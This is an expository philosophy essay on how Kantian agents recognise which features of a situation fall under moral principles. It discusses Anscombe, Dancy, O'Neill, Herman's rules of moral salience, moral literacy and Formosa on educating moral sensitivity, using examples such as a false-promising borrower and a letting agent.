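# Moral salience and human sensibility in the application of universal principles

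## The question and the Kantian ideas it rests on

Kantian ethics is the family of moral theories that descends from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Its central claim is that morality rests on a principle of reason, which therefore binds every being that can reason, whatever that being wants or feels. To apply such a general principle, an agent has to recognize the particular situations it covers. The American philosopher Barbara Herman holds that learned patterns of attention, which she calls rules of moral salience, help agents do this. A feature of a situation is morally salient to an agent when it stands out to her as calling for moral attention.

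If Herman is right, an agent could have a sound principle, reason faultlessly from it, and still do wrong because she didn't notice what mattered. If people notice such things only because they have feelings and needs and grow up among others who have them too, then an agent that only reasons (a machine, perhaps) might apply good principles in some cases and miss others. Whether that follows depends partly on what Kant took a principle to be and how he thought people use one.

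### Maxims and the categorical imperative

Kant's test of conduct applies to maxims, not directly to outward acts. A maxim is the principle on which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is an act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. Two people who sign identical loan agreements may be acting on different maxims if one intends to repay and the other does not.

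In a footnote to *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant says that reason forms a maxim in accord with the conditions of the person whose maxim it is, including her ignorance and her inclinations. A maxim therefore describes the situation as the agent takes it to be and leaves out whatever she has failed to see.

A hypothetical imperative, in Kant's terms, requires anyone who wills an end to will the means to it, and it no longer binds someone who gives up that end. A categorical imperative commands without any such condition. Kant thinks there is only one, which he states in several formulas. The formula of universal law permits only maxims that one can will as a law for everyone. The formula of humanity requires treating persons, including oneself, always as ends and never merely as means.

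Kant's clearest example is the false promise. A man needs money. He knows he will not be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay it by a fixed date. Kant asks whether he may make the promise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, reads the formula of universal law as a procedure with four steps. The man first frames his maxim, which is to borrow money whenever he believes he is short of it and to promise repayment that he knows will never come. He then recasts the maxim as a law of nature, under which everyone in his position does the same. Third, he asks whether he can conceive of a world with that law in which he also acts on his maxim. He cannot, because where everyone in need promises falsely, and everyone knows it, no one believes such promises and his own would not get him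 a loan. He would have to imagine a world in which the practice of promising both exists, because his plan depends on it, and does not exist, because the law has destroyed it. A maxim that fails this third step gives rise to what Kant calls a perfect duty, which allows no exception for the sake of inclination. Had the maxim passed, the man would have gone on to ask whether he could rationally will to act on it in such a world. A maxim that fails this fourth step gives rise to an imperfect duty, which requires the agent to adopt some end but leaves her latitude in how and how far to pursue it.

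The contradiction exists even if this particular borrower would get away with his lie. Kant distinguishes whether a lie is prudent from whether it is right, and he grants that lying may sometimes be prudent.

The formula of humanity gives the same verdict more directly. The borrower's plan works only if the lender does not know about it, so the lender cannot agree to it or share its purpose. The borrower is therefore using the lender merely as a means. An honest borrower also uses the lender, but on terms the lender can accept, which the formula allows.

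### A law for all rational beings and its application to human ones

Kant argues that moral requirements, if there are any, apply to all rational beings because they are necessary, meaning that they hold no matter what a person wants. We learn from experience what people want and how they behave, but all of that could have been otherwise, so such facts cannot establish a requirement that holds regardless. The ground of moral law must therefore lie in reason itself, which means the law is not confined to one species. Kant says explicitly that the command not to lie binds other rational beings as well as humans. A rule derived from a feeling or propensity peculiar to humans could serve as a person's maxim but not as a law.

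Kant's argument establishes only what duty would have to be like if it exists. He says that he has not yet proved that it does, and he leaves that proof to the last part of the book. The conditional claim is enough here, because anyone who accepts it must suppose that a rational Martian or a rational machine would be bound by the same law.

Kant denies that morality borrows anything from the study of human nature, but he adds on the same page that its laws "require a power of judgment sharpened through experience" (4:389, the volume and page in the standard German edition). The power of judgment is his name for the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. Experience helps people distinguish the cases in which the laws apply. It also helps the laws influence the human will, because a creature with many inclinations finds it easier to grasp the idea of duty than to live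 by it. Kant makes the point more generally at 4:412, where he says that morality needs anthropology, meaning empirical knowledge of human beings, for its application to them, although philosophers must first set morality out without any such knowledge.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, published twelve years later, Kant moved principles of application, which take account of the particular nature of human beings, into the metaphysics of morals itself. He left practical anthropology only the study of what in human nature helps or hinders people in following the law. Borges (2017), in an article also titled *The Metaphysics of Morals*, quotes Kant's summary at 6:217 that such a metaphysics cannot rest on anthropology but can still be applied to it. Borges reads this as an advance reply to critics who find Kant's ethics ineffective, since Kant never meant to produce principles that nobody could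 apply. But as *Humanity as an Idea, as an Ideal* points out, human beings are not purely rational and we seem to know their characteristics partly by observation, which makes it hard to say what place those characteristics can have in a theory that claims to proceed from reason alone. The usual response is to separate the ground of a duty from its content. For example, the empirical fact that people depend on one another's word does not make deceit wrong, but without some such fact nobody could say what deceiving a human being consists in.

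"Application" covers two different activities. One is working out what duties the categorical imperative gives human beings in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the imperative rarely applies directly to actions. It grounds a set of middle-level principles about lying, coercion, beneficence and so on, which a philosopher can derive once and write down. The other activity is recognising, in a particular situation, that one of those principles applies to the person one is dealing with. No one can do this in advance, and Kant granted that moral laws cannot "have regard to every little circumstance". Moral salience belongs mainly to this second activity, which each agent has to carry out afresh.

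Elsewhere in the *Groundwork* Kant can seem to take the qualification back. He says that he needs no shrewdness or knowledge of the world to tell whether his will is good; he need only ask whether he could will his maxim as a universal law. Ordinary human reason, he says, finds its way very well with this compass in "all the cases that come before it". But here he is describing how easy the test is for someone who already has a case and a maxim to consider, and he leaves open how cases come before that person.

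### From a situation to an act

It helps to lay out the whole path, with the borrower as the example:

1. The agent perceives a situation. The borrower sees the lender, hears him ask about the date of repayment, and remembers the state of his own accounts.
2. The agent notices some features as morally important. It strikes the borrower that the lender is relying on his word, and that his word is worthless.
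3. The agent frames a maxim, which in this case mentions both the promise and the knowledge that he will not keep it.
4. The agent tests the maxim against the categorical imperative, or against a more specific duty that derives from it.
5. The agent acts, or holds back.

The list is a reconstruction, not Kant's own. The procedure that O'Neill and Rawls describe covers only framing and testing the maxim, which come after perceiving and noticing. Kant's story reflects this order, though probably not intentionally. His borrower "has conscience enough" to ask whether the promise would be contrary to duty, so he is uneasy about the right thing from the start. In practice the stages also overlap. People often perceive and notice at once, and someone who gets an odd result from the test may look at the situation again.

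Perceiving something is different from noticing it. A borrower might perceive the lender's trusting expression, and be able to describe it a week later, without ever seeing it as a reason for or against anything.

Much of the debate concerns how far this noticing draws on what Kant calls sensibility, the capacity to be affected, which includes both perception and feeling. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant defines feeling narrowly, as the susceptibility to pleasure or pain. Human agents also have inclinations, which are desires that depend on sensation and, in his view, always indicate a need.

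A purely rational agent, by contrast, reasons correctly from principles and facts but has no feelings, needs or inclinations. It could get its facts from a camera or a database, but it lacks the side of sensibility that consists in being pleased, hurt or in want. It also differs from Kant's holy will, which cannot help willing what the law requires. A computer program that drew correct conclusions from rules and data, and wanted nothing, would be a candidate. By definition, this agent reasons well from the facts it takes up, but the definition leaves open which facts those will be.

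### Lopsided application

That gap allows an agent to apply a principle lopsidedly, which means using it correctly on the cases she notices while missing or misdescribing others that it covers. The term refers to a pattern of such failures rather than a single oversight. For example, a lopsided agent might be scrupulous about false promises of money but fail to notice false promises of affection. A critic who checked her reasoning line by line would find no mistake in it.

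Sometimes a person misses a relevant feature. Suppose it never occurs to the borrower that the lender is counting on repayment. His maxim is then to ask an acquaintance for money when he is short of it. This maxim passes every test, as it should, because there is nothing wrong with it, but it leaves out what is wrong with the act.

The agent may also notice the feature but misdescribe it. The borrower knows he is saying something about repayment but thinks of it as a formality. He therefore frames his maxim in terms of a courtesy rather than a promise, and there is no contradiction in a world where everyone observes such courtesies.

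An agent can also make the opposite error and treat a morally irrelevant feature as relevant. Suppose a different borrower can repay the loan and intends to, but turns it down because the parties would have to sign on a Friday, which he believes is wrong. This error may look less harmful than those in the other cases, but he forgoes something permissible, and if he holds other people to the same standard, he will blame the innocent.

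All of these differ from giving a noticed feature the wrong weight. A borrower may see that the lender trusts him, call the promise a promise, and still let his own distress count for more. On Kant's account, such a person usually wants the rule against false promises to stand but makes an exception for himself, perhaps only this once, and the exception seems to him trivial or forced on him. One can argue with him because he already has the neglected consideration in mind, whereas someone who has missed the feature must first have it pointed out. The two errors can be hard to tell apart because they may lead to exactly the same act. An observer would have to learn how the agent saw the situation, which the act alone seldom reveals.

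Noticing comes before the maxim in the list of steps, but that order still needs an argument. Perhaps an agent could include everything she perceives in her maxim and use the test to determine what matters, in which case nothing would need to stand out beforehand. Whether noticing must come first is also a separate question from whether it is distinctively human. Noticing might be indispensable and still be possible for any being with enough experience of people, even one that feels nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several things that Kantians might think present and foreseeable AI systems lack, including moral feelings and a power of judgment that rules cannot fully determine. A being without feelings lacks moral feelings by definition, but a Kantian who claims that it must also lack this power of judgment needs to give a reason.

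## Why a principle cannot select its own cases

In a short passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant gives his reason for denying that rules could fully determine the power of judgment. The passage concerns rules of every kind, not only moral ones (A132–134/B171–174, the page numbers of the two editions).

### The regress of rules

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. To apply a rule, a person has to tell whether the case in front of her falls under it.
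2. Someone might try to help by giving her general instructions for telling.
3. Those instructions are themselves a rule, since they are meant for many cases.
4. She must therefore tell whether this case falls under the instructions, which is the kind of task she began with.
5. Another rule would leave her in the same position, however many she already had.
6. People do manage to apply rules. At some point, then, they recognise that a case falls under a rule without consulting a further one.

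The borrower, for example, knows that he must not make false promises. If he wonders whether nodding at the lender's "by the first of the month, then?" counts as a promise, a friend can tell him that a person promises when he knowingly leads someone to rely on his doing something. This definition may well help, but he still has to see that this lender is relying on this nod. If the friend then defined reliance, the borrower would have to judge whether that definition fit the case too.

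Kant's own examples are professionals. Dunn (2026) develops them in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, where a doctor may have the concept of typhoid but fail to diagnose a patient who has it, and a lawyer may understand the difference between homicide and manslaughter without seeing which applies to the defendant.

Making a principle more specific doesn't solve the problem. O'Neill (1986) points out in *The Power of Example* that a more specific principle is still a principle, and still leaves open exactly what to do. Pointing to a model isn't enough either. A pupil who tries to act as Christ or an admired neighbour acted will never be in quite the same situation, so she needs to know which features of the model's conduct mattered.

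Kant concludes that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He compares it to mother wit and adds that no school can make up for its lack, which suggests that it is innate. O'Neill reads Kant more mildly. He rules out an algorithm for judging and any formal course of instruction, but in the same passage he allows that examples sharpen judgment and calls them its go-cart, the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. Elsewhere he recommends asking each child in a class how to resolve tricky moral cases. *Kant on Enlightened Moral Pedagogy* (Merritt, 2011) connects the passage with Kant's ideal of thinking for oneself. Instruction gives a pupil something "borrowed from the insight of others", which becomes her own only when she can use it correctly.

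None of this is a problem for defenders of universal principles, who themselves stress, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in ethics* (1998), that principles are abstract and need judgment to supplement them. The regress argument shows only that some step in applying a rule must be taken without guidance from rules. It doesn't explain what happens at that step, and it gives no reason to think that only a creature with feelings could take it.

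### Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions

The regress starts from a rule that the agent already has. Someone who uses the formula of universal law must also supply the maxim herself, and a maxim contains a description of what she is doing.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a serious objection in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), where she wrote that Kant's rule about maxims "is useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She thought Kant's views on lying were so strict that it never occurred to him that anyone could relevantly describe a lie as anything but just a lie, for instance as a lie in such-and-such circumstances. She made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who assumed that the description of an act as theft is already settled.

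Her best-known illustration comes from *Intention*, which she had published the year before. O'Neill (2004) retells it in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*. By moving his arm up and down, a man is pumping water into a cistern, thereby poisoning a water supply, thereby poisoning the people in a villa, and thereby killing a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true of the same act. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, applies Kant's test to two of them and finds that everyone could move their arms, but the maxim of fatally poisoning the inhabitants of a house cannot become a universal law. The test therefore gives no result until somebody chooses a description, and it does not specify how to choose one.

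A Kantian can fairly object that "moving my arm" isn't a maxim, because a full maxim includes a purpose and nobody pumps water just to move their arm. This rules out some candidate maxims, but a hired man who knows the water is poisoned and pumps only to earn his wages still has a purpose that doesn't include the poisoning.

The agent cannot avoid choosing by putting everything she perceives into the maxim, because a sufficiently detailed maxim passes almost automatically. If the borrower's maxim mentions his own name, the date and the colour of the lender's coat, the corresponding law covers only one promise. Everyone else's promises remain as credible as before, and he gets his loan. Maxims are supposed to be general, as Dunn notes, so the agent must leave some details out and needs to know which ones she can safely omit.

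She might instead apply the test to different selections of features and see which ones alter the result. Twenty features give 2²⁰ selections, a little over a million. The main problem, though, is that adding the date and the coat can alter the result too, so a changed verdict is no sign that a feature matters morally. An agent with conflicting verdicts still has to decide which maxim to act on.

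It is also hard to see how anyone could draw up Anscombe's stipulations in advance. Later in the same paper she considers how plain facts support a description such as "he supplied me with potatoes". Normally it is enough that the grocer had potatoes carted to my house and left there. In unusual circumstances it isn't enough, for example if the carter was only storing them there overnight. She argues that no theory can provide for every such circumstance, because one can always imagine a further context that changes how the facts should be taken. Her point about descriptions is therefore close to Kant's point about rules.

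### Dancy's punishment example

Jonathan Dancy, another British philosopher, is a leading defender of particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles, because a feature that counts against one act may not count against another. Vaccarino Bremner discusses an example from his work of 2004 that shows how much can turn on one more fact. It has three parts:

- If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong. (p → q)
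- If you are causing someone pain, and the pain is a statutory punishment for a recognised offence, you are not doing something wrong. ((p & r) → ¬q)
- If you are causing someone pain as a statutory punishment for a recognised offence, and the court convicted that person unjustly, you are doing something wrong. ((p & r & s) → q)

Here p stands for causing pain, q for doing wrong, r for lawful punishment and s for the unjust conviction. Each line makes better sense as a statement of what it is reasonable to conclude from the facts noticed so far, which logicians call non-monotonic reasoning. The arrows can't be the "if … then" of elementary logic, because in that logic an extra premise never cancels a conclusion. There, p → q already implies (p & r) → q, so anyone who carries out a lawful sentence would be both doing wrong and not doing wrong.

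A defender of principles will want to write the exceptions in, but Anscombe's remarks about unusual circumstances suggest that the list of exceptions is unlikely to end. "Causing pain is wrong, except as the lawful punishment of someone justly convicted" gives the right answer in all three cases, but it also implies that dentists act wrongly when they cause pain. One could add an exception for medical treatment, which would then need its own exception for patients who have refused the treatment.

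The example shows more about noticing than about whether principles exist. Dancy takes it to establish particularism, on the ground that causing pain counts against an act in one context and not in another. But the three lines show only a verdict changing back and forth. Someone who believes in principles can reply that pain counts against the act every time, and that just punishment supplies a justification strong enough to outweigh it. A prison officer who has read the case file but missed the oddity in the evidence will stop at the second line, even though his inference from what he has taken in is good.

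Dancy makes this point against Kant. He says an agent can learn from the categorical imperative that it is wrong to act on a maxim she can't universalise, but she can't use it "as a test of whether a consideration is morally relevant".

### A letting agent and two maxims

For example, a landlord tells a letting agent to fill a flat fast. A woman rings about it and mentions that she must leave home tonight with her child. She doesn't have the deposit to hand. The agent could spend an hour persuading the landlord to wait for the money or finding her a room elsewhere, and he would lose only that hour. Instead, he tells her that the flat goes to the first person who can pay, then takes the next call.

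One maxim that fits what he did is "let to the first caller with a deposit, to fill the flat quickly". If this were a law of nature, every letting agent with an impatient landlord would do the same. He can easily conceive of that world, because people still rent flats in it, deposits still secure them, and his own plan works. He can also rationally will it, so the maxim passes. He might one day lose a flat himself because he has no deposit, but the law would still allow anyone to help people who can't pay, so it wouldn't take away help he might need.

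Another maxim that fits is "refuse someone in urgent need whom I could help with little sacrifice, to save an hour's work". A world in which everybody refuses such help is grim but conceivable, and he would save his hour in it. The maxim fails because he couldn't will that world. He can't be sure of achieving his own purposes unaided, so as a rational being he wants help to be available when they depend on it. If he willed the maxim as a law, he would be willing that nobody give him that help.

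O'Neill (2020), in *'What Ought We Do?' And Other Questions*, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. People who systematically get no help from others do not survive to deny help to anyone, so refusing help can't be a principle for all. The letting agent's maxim is narrower than the refusal of all help that she discusses, but refusals do that kind of damage when the need is urgent.

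The letting agent applies the same test correctly in both versions and makes no logical mistake. Both times he reasons that a person may act on a maxim only if it passes the test, that this is his maxim, and that it passes (or fails). The only premise that differs in substance is the one identifying his maxim. Dunn explains that in Kant's account of the syllogism, the power of judgment supplies this minor premise, which brings the particular case under the general rule. "Without minor premises reasoning cannot be practical", O'Neill wrote in 1986. Checking the agent's facts would not reveal an error either, since he did hold the flat for the first caller with a deposit and did refuse someone in urgent need.

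It matters which maxim he actually acted on. If he understood what the woman said, felt awkward, and told himself he was only following the usual procedure, he was acting on the maxim of refusal and hiding it behind the deposit maxim. If he applied the test honestly, he would see that his maxim fails. Anscombe's objection has little force against Kant here, because the test applies to the maxim a person acts on, not the most flattering one he can compose. But he may have heard "tonight, with my child" as the sort of thing callers say, a detail about moving dates. Then the deposit maxim was sincerely his, and he could examine his conscience at length and still find a permissible principle.

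Helping others is an imperfect duty, so he could decline to help this caller because he was already late to help another. That does not show he did nothing wrong, because he may not make a policy of ignoring urgent need to save himself an hour. Whether he was doing that depends on whether he recognised the need.

### O'Neill's reply

In the 2004 essay O'Neill argues that the problem affects every kind of ethics that judges acts under descriptions, not only Kant's. It affects even the kind Anscombe preferred, which forbids killing the innocent whatever the consequences, because somebody has to see that a particular act is a killing of the innocent. In *Intention* Anscombe had suggested asking what report would immediately come to mind for someone who couldn't see what was happening. O'Neill answers that several might come to mind, or the wrong one. This is a good reply to Anscombe's preference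 for older kinds of ethics, although Kantians still have the problem.

O'Neill's more ambitious reply is that the objection treats the agent as a spectator. In *From Principles to Practice* (2018), she contrasts knowledge, which aims to fit the world, with action, which aims to change it. A spectator can ask which of a finished deed's many descriptions matters, but a person deciding what to do has no deed to describe yet. Philosophers distinguish an act-type, such as telling a lie, from an act-token, such as the lie someone told her grandmother last Christmas. In a passage that Dunn quotes, O'Neill says that we have no act-token "until the deed is done", and by then the practical problem is over. Principles guide a choice among types of action. The article *Normativity and Practical Judgement* likewise holds that norms aim to guide action rather than describe the world, and that they can't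 fully specify which particular act to do.

An agent decides what to do by looking for a course of action that respects all her principles at once. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the collection *From Principles to Practice* calls this a significant new contribution and repeats O'Neill's example of a shopper deciding whether to buy margarine. The shopper considers what she can afford and what her spouse likes to eat, while following norms against stealing and assaulting the shopkeeper. These considerations rule out many options, though they may not leave a single best purchase.

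This answers part of Anscombe's objection. If the letting agent must respect several principles together, he can't stop once the deposit maxim passes its test. He has to look for a way of filling the flat that doesn't also involve ignoring someone in urgent need. The man at the pump need only ask, before he touches the handle, whether he would be poisoning people. He doesn't have to rank all the true descriptions of what he would be doing. So a Kantian doesn't need a method for finding the one correct description of every act.

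She still needs to know which descriptions make a difference. Dancy's prison officer would be both causing pain and carrying out a just sentence, and he can't treat every troubling description as decisive without giving up punishment altogether. The problem may also arise before anyone acts. Dunn observes that people usually begin with a fairly specific action in mind and then look for the maxim it falls under. The letting agent, about to end the call, is considering one specific action, which already has at least two descriptions.

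The reviewer objects for a related reason. Someone who has to break bad news imagines different ways of saying it and considers how each would strike this particular listener. She looks at the scene as a spectator does, but in order to act.

O'Neill's reply does not account for the letting agent's own failure. The act may lie in the future, but the woman's need is present, and he must recognise it before a principle of helping can guide him. O'Neill grants this, writing that "if we do not notice the bullying we cannot consider whether to desist". But she classes noticing as a theoretical matter, a preliminary to practical judgment, since a person who has noticed the bullying must still decide what to do about it. Vaccarino Bremner thinks this separates noticing from practical judgment too sharply, because someone who sees bullying where they might have seen teasing is already most of the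 way towards stepping in.

O'Neill has the stronger position on one point in this exchange. As she pointed out in a 1986 article, a person may come to see that a relative's place in the family is close to slavery and still not know what to do. But it makes little practical difference whether noticing belongs to practical judgment or comes just before it, because an agent who fails to notice goes wrong in either case. O'Neill said in the same article that an agent may not realise that a situation calls for action, and that principles apply only once the agent has some appraisal of the case. She looked for help in what Kant calls reflecting judgment, the search for a concept to fit a case. Herman answers that people bring rules of moral salience to the case before they frame a maxim.

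## Herman's rules of moral salience

Herman first described these rules in a 1985 article, "The Practice of Moral Judgment", and reused the title for a 1993 book of essays. She agrees with particularists such as Dancy that the categorical imperative can't show an agent which features of a situation matter. In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) explains Herman's account of how agents recognize these features, then argues against it. On her account, agents use the rules of moral salience to identify the features that go into a maxim before they frame it.

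### What the rules do

The rules apply to a situation as someone with an ordinary upbringing perceives it. The letting agent hears a woman asking about a flat, without having to work out from the sounds that there is a caller, and he already understands deposits, landlords and having nowhere to sleep. His upbringing may or may not have also made him ready to hear "I must leave home tonight" as bearing on what he may do.

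Herman writes, in a passage Formosa (2021) quotes in *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity*, that the rules enable an agent to "pick out those elements of his circumstances or of his proposed actions" that need moral attention. The borrower, for example, should notice both that the lender trusts him and that the words he is about to speak are a promise.

Rules of moral salience help a person form a maxim that the categorical imperative can usefully test. If the letting agent has registered the caller's need, his maxim is the one about refusing help, which fails the test. The rule of salience only ensures that the right maxim is tested, and does not itself establish that refusing is wrong.

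Tsu gives these rules the form "x is morally salient", where x might be lying, stealing, helping someone or ending a life. Such a rule doesn't indicate whether the feature counts for or against an act, or how much. This differs from the prima facie duties of the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven features, such as having made a promise, and held that each has the same moral relevance wherever it occurs. If a promise conflicts with a stranger's need, someone who follows Ross already has two reasons and must decide which is stronger, while someone with only Herman's rules knows to attend to both but doesn't yet know whether either gives her a duty here. So Herman writes that the rules are "not themselves moral rules", as Vaccarino Bremner reports.

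Herman treats the rules of moral salience as part of how an agent perceives, so the agent doesn't have to consult them. The rules "constitute the structure of moral sensitivity", Herman writes, though Tsu disputes this sentence. If the agent did have to consult a rule about urgent need, she would first have to tell that this caller's remark fell under it, and Kant's regress would begin again. A well-trained agent hears a plea for help without first classifying what she hears, just as a fluent reader recognizes a word without applying spelling rules to its letters.

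Formosa, following the philosopher Peggy DesAutels, objects that Herman's approach overstates what consciously accessible, ready-made rules can do. The objection would be serious if Herman meant rules that people recite to themselves. It is much weaker against trained habits of perception, although it suggests that "rule" is a loose name for them, since nobody could write such habits out in full.

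### Yellow shoelaces and false alarms

Tsu doubts that any stock of rules could cover everything that might matter, because almost any feature can become morally salient in the right setting. The color of your shoelaces matters if you promised your girlfriend you would wear yellow ones on a date. The day of the week matters if a friend who died saving your life in the war is being buried on Tuesday. People can hold only a limited number of rules in mind, and those rules are unlikely to cover features like these.

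Herman could answer that the relevant rule concerns promises, and that anyone who takes promises seriously will attend to what she has promised. Tsu replies that a man may take his promise seriously and still, after a long day's work, not notice what is on his shoes. Tsu is right that having the rule doesn't guarantee noticing, but a tired proofreader also misses misprints, and that doesn't mean she can't spell. In Tsu's own example, the man changes his laces as soon as his girlfriend reminds him. His sensitivity to promises explains why the reminder works, even though he still needed it.

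Tsu's other objection is that the rules have exceptions. Pain doesn't seem morally salient when someone agrees to a blood test, and neither does lying in a game of bluff. He says an agent who saw such cases through Herman's rules would be having a moral hallucination. Herman had anticipated exceptions. She argued that rules meant to guide an ordinary person's perception can't be very complex, so they can't include all the exceptions that a rule for final judgments would need.

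This seems a good answer, because an exception affects the two kinds of rule differently. "Causing pain is wrong" is false in the nurse's case until someone amends it. "Pain needs attention" only requires her to take a moment to look at the patient, see that he has agreed to the needle, and carry on. Tsu's objection to the word "constitute" is stronger. If people often see at once that a particular pain is of no moral interest, then something besides the rules is shaping what they see.

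### What makes some rules better than others

Parents and neighbours have taught children to notice all sorts of things, such as a stranger's caste, an insult to the family, or whether a woman is out alone. If the rules of salience were only whatever a community teaches, we would have no grounds for saying that one community's rules are better than another's.

Herman grounds the rules of moral salience in the moral law. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant called our awareness of being bound by the law a "fact of reason", meaning that we find it in ourselves rather than derive it from anything more basic. On Vaccarino Bremner's account, Herman thinks that through this awareness we recognize ourselves as moral agents, which directs us to the conditions of human agency. Vaccarino Bremner disputes that Kant's text supports this reading. Tsu instead connects the rules with the formula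 of humanity, so that there should be a rule for a feature if it bears on treating persons as ends.

By this standard, a rule about lying is justified because a liar gets what he wants by bypassing another person's judgment. A rule that makes a household notice a servant's insolence but not his exhaustion is unjustified, because insolence hardly affects anyone's standing as a person, while exhaustion does. Members of that household could frame sincere maxims about insolence all their lives, and many of those maxims would pass Kant's test.

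The standard is the same for everyone, but rules of moral salience depend on culture and education, so two communities might each have sound rules that differ a good deal. Connecting "persons are ends" with advice as specific as "listen for callers who have nowhere to go" requires what Herman calls middle theory, which, as Wilson quotes her in *Middle Theory, Inner Freedom, and Moral Health*, "lies between the high theory of value and the low theory of application". A middle theory describes the contingent structure of rational agency in human beings and the ways their nature and circumstances make it vulnerable. For example, humans have bodies that tire, rely on what others tell them and fool themselves about their motives, none of which follows from their being rational. Herman connects such facts with the principles of application that Kant called for in the *Metaphysics of Morals*.

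Herman's treatment of lying shows what a middle theory adds. She prefers a presumption in favour of truthfulness, based on people's dependence on one another's word. She rejects both a strict ban on lying and deciding case by case, because neither captures what matters about telling the truth. Someone who understands the basis of this presumption knows better which truths she owes to whom, and can recognise the unusual case in which a lie doesn't undermine what the presumption protects.

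Wilson thinks Kant already supplied much of the theory in his account of duties to oneself. Drunkenness is a vice because it leaves a person temporarily incapable of anything that takes skill and deliberation. Servility weakens the sense of self-worth that gives conscience its weight. A miser starts by saving sensibly, puts off enjoying his savings, and ends up judging every decision by its effect on his hoard.

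Self-deception bears most directly on salience. In one of Wilson's examples, I believe I have a duty to help others, but I also badly want to inherit a rich relative's estate. I am kind to her and describe this to myself as beneficence. In another, I want to help a friend when someone else needs me more, and I come to think of my friend's need as more urgent. I don't set out to lie to myself in either case, but my desire shapes the description that my conscience judges. Someone with excellent rules of salience could make the same mistake, which suggests that the rules should also cover the agent herself, so that she notices when she stands to gain from an act.

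Wilson's remedy is honesty with other people. Discussing a plan with a trusted friend gives me some distance from what I want, and lying about it deprives me of that help. Even a lie that wrongs nobody else can therefore do some harm to the liar.

According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Herman's 2007 collection *Moral Literacy*, she keeps Kant's sharp divisions between reason and desire and between principle and judgment, but "builds an empirical bridge" across each one, using facts about how people depend on society and how fragile their agency is.

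### Moral literacy

The collection takes its title from two lectures Herman gave at Stanford, in which she turned from the rules to the people who learn them. In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) defines moral literacy as "a basic, learned capacity to acquire and use moral knowledge in judgment and action". Literacy takes more than knowing facts. Someone who can name and date the great nineteenth-century operas is not musically literate if they can't hear the difference between Mozart and Verdi.

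Moral literacy begins when a child grasps that persons differ from things and have claims on her. Her upbringing then gives her a vocabulary of basic wrongs and injuries. She starts with rules, much as a novice cook starts with recipes and panics when she gets a measurement wrong. An experienced cook can set recipes aside and trust her own taste. Herman thinks morality is different, because a person who acts in a new way still has to justify herself to the people she affects, in terms they share.

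The mature agent comes to understand what each rule is for. To someone who lacks this understanding, a rule is like an unmarked peg in a complicated structure, which might come out harmlessly or bring everything down.

Herman first says that literacy, unlike speech, does not arise naturally from social life. She later conjectures that a minimal moral capacity arises through ordinary child-rearing, as language does. These remarks are consistent if being raised by people is enough to give someone a bare responsiveness to persons, while reading a moral situation well takes deliberate teaching.

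Herman calls the skill nearly universal because its subject matter and its standard of competence are presumably the same in every moral community. Any conception of morality has to give persons a special status, and a normal adult anywhere needs to be able to recognise the claims that go with it. Herman is describing what adults ought to be able to do, and she doesn't estimate how many can. But people can use the skill only in a local idiom. A person can't learn to recognise insults in general, any more than she can learn to read without reading some particular language. She learns what counts as an insult, a promise or a favour among the people she lives with, and if she moves to another community she may have trouble recognising them for a while.

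Literacy in this sense doesn't make a person good, since someone may see exactly what a situation calls for and do nothing about it. Herman illustrates this with two observers of someone who needs help. One sees only that there is pain and that it should stop. The other sees a teenage mother of three, overwhelmed by responsibility and poverty, and offers some grudging charity. The first may still do more for her, because he asks how he can help and, while helping, learns about abuse and neglect that the better-informed observer never hears of.

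A person keeps noticing what matters morally as she acts. The letting agent, for example, might have learned how serious the caller's trouble was by asking one question. But noticing more isn't always better. In triage, medical staff have to exaggerate a few features of each case and ignore many that would normally matter.

### How to teach sensitivity

Formosa's essay is about how teachers and learners can improve this skill. He borrows the Four Component Model from moral psychology, which divides moral expertise into sensitivity (recognising that a situation has a moral side), judgment, focus (giving morality priority) and action. The model lists seven skills under each component, and Formosa looks in Kant for each of the seven that make up sensitivity. He objects that Herman makes sensitivity too narrow and underplays emotion and communication with others. The objection about communication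 applies better to her earlier essays than to the Stanford lectures, in which much of the correction comes from other people's complaints.

Two of the skills concern taking in information. One is reading and expressing emotions. A person who can't tell that someone is upset may never reach the question of whether to help. The other is managing strong emotion, which can also get in the way, since someone in a rage sees little apart from what enraged him. Kant, adapting the Stoics, advised turning one's attention elsewhere until the feeling weakens. He also thought practice could cultivate the gentler feelings, so that someone who makes a habit of helping people gradually comes to love them.

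The other is taking other people's perspectives. Kant's maxim for this is to think oneself into the place of every other person, and Formosa stresses that Kant adds "in communication with human beings". Someone who merely imagines another's point of view may bring her own oddities into it, so she needs to talk to people unlike herself. Formosa also says that art and literature can help.

Three more skills affect how a person organises what she takes in. People pay more attention to those they care about, so Formosa recommends Kant's cosmopolitan education, which teaches pupils to take an interest in what is best for the world. They also need to understand cultural differences, because a gesture that shows respect in one place may not in another. And they need to control their biases. Modern remedies for bias include repeated exposure to examples that contradict a stereotype. Formosa finds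 something similar in Kant, who wrote that his spirit bows before a humble common man of upright character, however high he holds his head.

Kant himself is an awkward example for this part of the theory, because he formulated the principle of humanity but applied it unevenly. Formosa acknowledges the sexist and racist elements in Kant's work, which seem to show that Kant never seriously engaged with the perspectives of women or of people from other cultures.

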